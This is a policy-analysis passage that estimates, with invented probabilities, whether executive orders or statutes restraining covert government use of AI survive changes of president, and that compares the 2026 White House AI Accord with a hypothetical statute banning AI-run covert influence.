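In the basic game, State A's type never changes. In an appendix on type shift, Patell and Guest let a restrained State A become aggressive with probability *p* after it has made its promise. State B then expects to lose *p* × V_B if it holds back, and loses *c* for certain if it attacks. It therefore holds back only if *p* is no more than *c*/V_B, which is again 25% with the numbers above. So State B could attack even if it were certain that the president who made the promise was sincere, because a later president might be aggressive.

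The higher the stakes, the less doubt State B can tolerate. If it expected to lose 500 rather than 20, it could not tolerate a chance of aggression above 1%. The risk also grows with the number of elections. If each new president has a 15% chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one of the next two will be is about 28%, so a rival that could tolerate one change of president might not tolerate two.

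The appendix makes the strong assumption that *m* does not stop leaders who have become aggressive. If they still stood to gain 10 and lose 12 by breaking the promise, they would keep it, and the change would do no harm. But a new president may expect to gain much more, perhaps because the AI has improved, or may care little about a reputation that someone else built. A drafter should therefore set the penalty high enough to deter the most tempted successor who seems at all likely, not just the president who signs.

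A restraint doesn't always have to last forever. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up or the balance of power changes in some other way. The first step in an estimate is to choose a period, such as the next two changes of president.

### Chances of survival over two changes of president

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that half of new presidents want to remove a restraint, and that those who try succeed 95% of the time if it is an executive order and 10% of the time if it is a statute. Assume that each president's wishes are independent of the last one's, and that nobody restores a restraint once it is gone.

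The chance that the restraint survives one change of administration is 1 − *ws*, where *w* is the share of presidents who want to remove it and *s* is their chance of success. This is 52.5% for an order (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) and 95% for a statute. Squaring these figures gives the chance of surviving two changes, about 28% for the order and 90% for the statute.

The chance that the text of a restraint stays in force through one change of administration is 1 − *ws*, where *w* is the chance that the new president wants it gone and *s* is the chance that a president who wants it gone can remove it. The chance of compliance is lower, because a president who cannot remove the restraint may secretly breach it. Suppose the chance of such a breach, *b*, is 30%. The chance of compliance is then 1 − *ws* − *w*(1 − *s*)*b*.

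| | Order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Text survives two changes | 28% | 90% |
| Agencies also comply throughout | 27% | 66% |

The order's figure hardly falls, because a president who dislikes an order can nearly always revoke it and seldom needs to violate it. The statute's figure falls by 24 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who checked only whether the statute had been repealed would badly overestimate how well it was working.

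The result for the statute depends heavily on the chance of a secret breach, which is also the input that outsiders know least about:

| Chance that a president who cannot remove the restraint breaches it | Order: compliance over two changes | Statute: compliance over two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 90% |
| 10% | 27% | 82% |
| 30% | 27% | 66% |
| 60% | 26% | 46% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

If every president who wanted the restraint gone cheated, the legal form would make no difference. Both figures would be 25%, the chance that neither president wanted it gone.

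A drafter can use the same arithmetic to decide where to put the most effort. Halving the statute's chance of repeal, from 10% to 5%, raises compliance from 66% to only 69%, while halving the chance of a secret breach, from 30% to 15%, raises it to 78%. Once a restraint is in statute, stronger inspection will probably raise compliance more than another obstacle to repeal would.

The improvement could also be enough to change a rival's decision. In the example above, State B could tolerate a 25% chance of aggression. If it treated any breach as aggression and believed the estimate, lowering the statute's chance of failure from 34% to 22% would reassure it.

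### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption that presidents are independent of each other matters much more for an order than for a statute. American presidents often succeed someone from the other party and reverse their predecessor's policies, as they did with the rules on drone strikes. If exactly one of the next two presidents wants the restraint gone, the order's chance of compliance drops from 27% to about 4%, because that president will almost certainly remove it. The statute's chance drops only from 66% to 63%.

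Both parties may instead come to accept the restraint, or both may turn against it. If there is a 50% chance that both presidents want it gone and a 50% chance that neither does, compliance is about 50% for the order and 70% for the statute. An order's prospects therefore depend mostly on whether the other party supports it, and the best evidence of that support may be what the party's likely candidates have said about the order.

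The 10% estimate for the chance that a statute is repealed is little better than a guess, because there are too few past cases to establish a rate. Congress repealed the Clark Amendment on aid to Angola's rebels after nine years, while its 2015 law on interrogation is still in force. The chance also depends on who controls the next Congress, and on whether the restraint is a separate law or one provision in a defence bill of more than a thousand pages.

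The arithmetic treats any removal as permanent, which may make orders look worse than they are. President Biden, for example, brought back limits on drone strikes that President Trump had loosened. A restraint that keeps returning is more useful than one that disappears for good, although a covert operation can do lasting damage during the four years without it.

It also assumes that nobody breaks the rule under a president who supports it. This is too optimistic, since the CIA chemist kept his shellfish toxin after President Nixon's ban. Adding a 5% chance of such a breach under each president would lower the statute's figure from 66% to 60%.

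A range reflects this much uncertainty better than a single number. A legislator could ask people from both parties to estimate each input separately and then see which disagreements change the answer. They should write down their estimates before the election, because afterwards it will be tempting to claim the result was obvious.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to have:

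- internal controls that monitor its models, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the whole system.

The first deadlines were set two months later, on 3 December, when the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These dates help in judging whether the Accord will last, because a company that misses them under the president who signed it is unlikely to do better under the next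 president.

The Accord covers how companies control their models, and nobody presented it as a limit on covert action. Still, how much it restrains covert use is worth examining because it is the most prominent recent American promise about frontier AI.

For comparison, a hypothetical permanent statute on covert influence would bar every federal agency, and anyone working for one, from using AI to run false identities to influence politics in a foreign country. It would define its main terms, deny money for the activity and require inspectors to report any breach to the intelligence committees. Its only exception would be for countries where American forces are fighting in publicly acknowledged hostilities.

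| Question | White House Accord | Hypothetical statute |
|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid the covert use in question? | No | Yes, with one public exception |
| Who can end it? | Each company can simply stop following it | Congress, by passing another law |
| What does a breach cost, and who pays? | The company suffers bad publicity and possibly a consumer protection case | The agency loses money, and its officers risk prosecution |
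| Who outside the executive would find out? | The company's auditor and board | The intelligence committees, and sometimes technology companies and researchers |
| Who decides what the words mean? | Each company | Agency lawyers at first, within definitions that Congress wrote |
| Can outsiders read all of it? | Yes | Yes |

The Accord fails on the most important question, which is whether it restrains covert government use at all. The companies promised that their models would "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but when an agency orders a model to break into a foreign port's network, the access is intended. Even if every company kept the Accord through ten changes of president, the CIA would be as free to use their models in secret as it would be without the Accord.

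The Accord has some strengths as a promise about companies' conduct. The companies said they would adopt the controls whether or not the law required it, so a new president cannot end their commitment by signing an order. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that failed to keep its public promises. That threat gives companies a reason to comply, but it does not deter an intelligence agency.

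Even for companies, the commitments are loose. The Accord provides no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could claim to comply while running very different checks. Several large suppliers are also outside it. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same article reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

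The Accord leaves open the possibility of writing its steps into law. That looks unlikely for now, since the vice president said on the day of the signing that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A law that copied the Accord would be harder to drop, but it would still constrain only the companies.

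Outsiders can read the Accord, but they may not be able to read a separate framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. In August the White House would not say whether it would publish that framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A foreign government or a legislator would need the text to estimate whether the framework will last.

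An executive order Trump signed on the same day as the Accord shows why a statute should contain its own definitions. In it, he told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. The order does not change the wording of statutes, but if an agency's own rules used the new term, whoever wrote the definition could decide which systems those rules covered.

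### The hypothetical statute

The statute does much better on the checklist, though the consequences of a breach fall unevenly. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts, so a president who ordered a breach would mainly face political consequences. The officers who carried it out would not have that immunity.

Covert influence campaigns are more likely to be discovered than most secret operations, because false personas need an audience. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. The campaign began in 2020 under Trump and continued for some months after Biden took office. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts, but only after the campaign had ended. AI could make such accounts harder to recognise by giving each one its own style and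 history, so the statute would still need inspectors with access to the agencies' records.

Agency lawyers would look for ways to read the word "influence" narrowly. They might argue that personas which only spread true information do not influence politics, or that a campaign about vaccines concerns health rather than politics. Congress could prevent the second argument by covering attempts to change public opinion on any subject, but the broader ban would be harder to pass.

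One can also reasonably argue against having the statute at all, because rival governments run covert influence campaigns and the United States would be giving up one way to answer them. It could still reply openly, through diplomats and broadcasters, but people in some countries might distrust anything with an American label. A president who faced a hostile campaign in an allied country shortly before an election there would be strongly tempted to break the law. Congress could reduce the temptation by adding a procedure for approving specific exceptions, but that would make the ban easier to weaken.

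An estimate for a statute also has to include the chance that it passes. On the invented figures, the chance of compliance over two changes of president is 66% for a statute and 27% for an order. If Congress has only a 20% chance of passing the statute before the first change, the statute's overall chance falls to about 13%, less than half that of an order the president is ready to sign today. The statute would need about a 40% chance of passing to match the order. Supporters could pursue both. If the president signs the order now and Congress then has a 20% chance of replacing it with the statute, the combined chance of compliance is about 35%.
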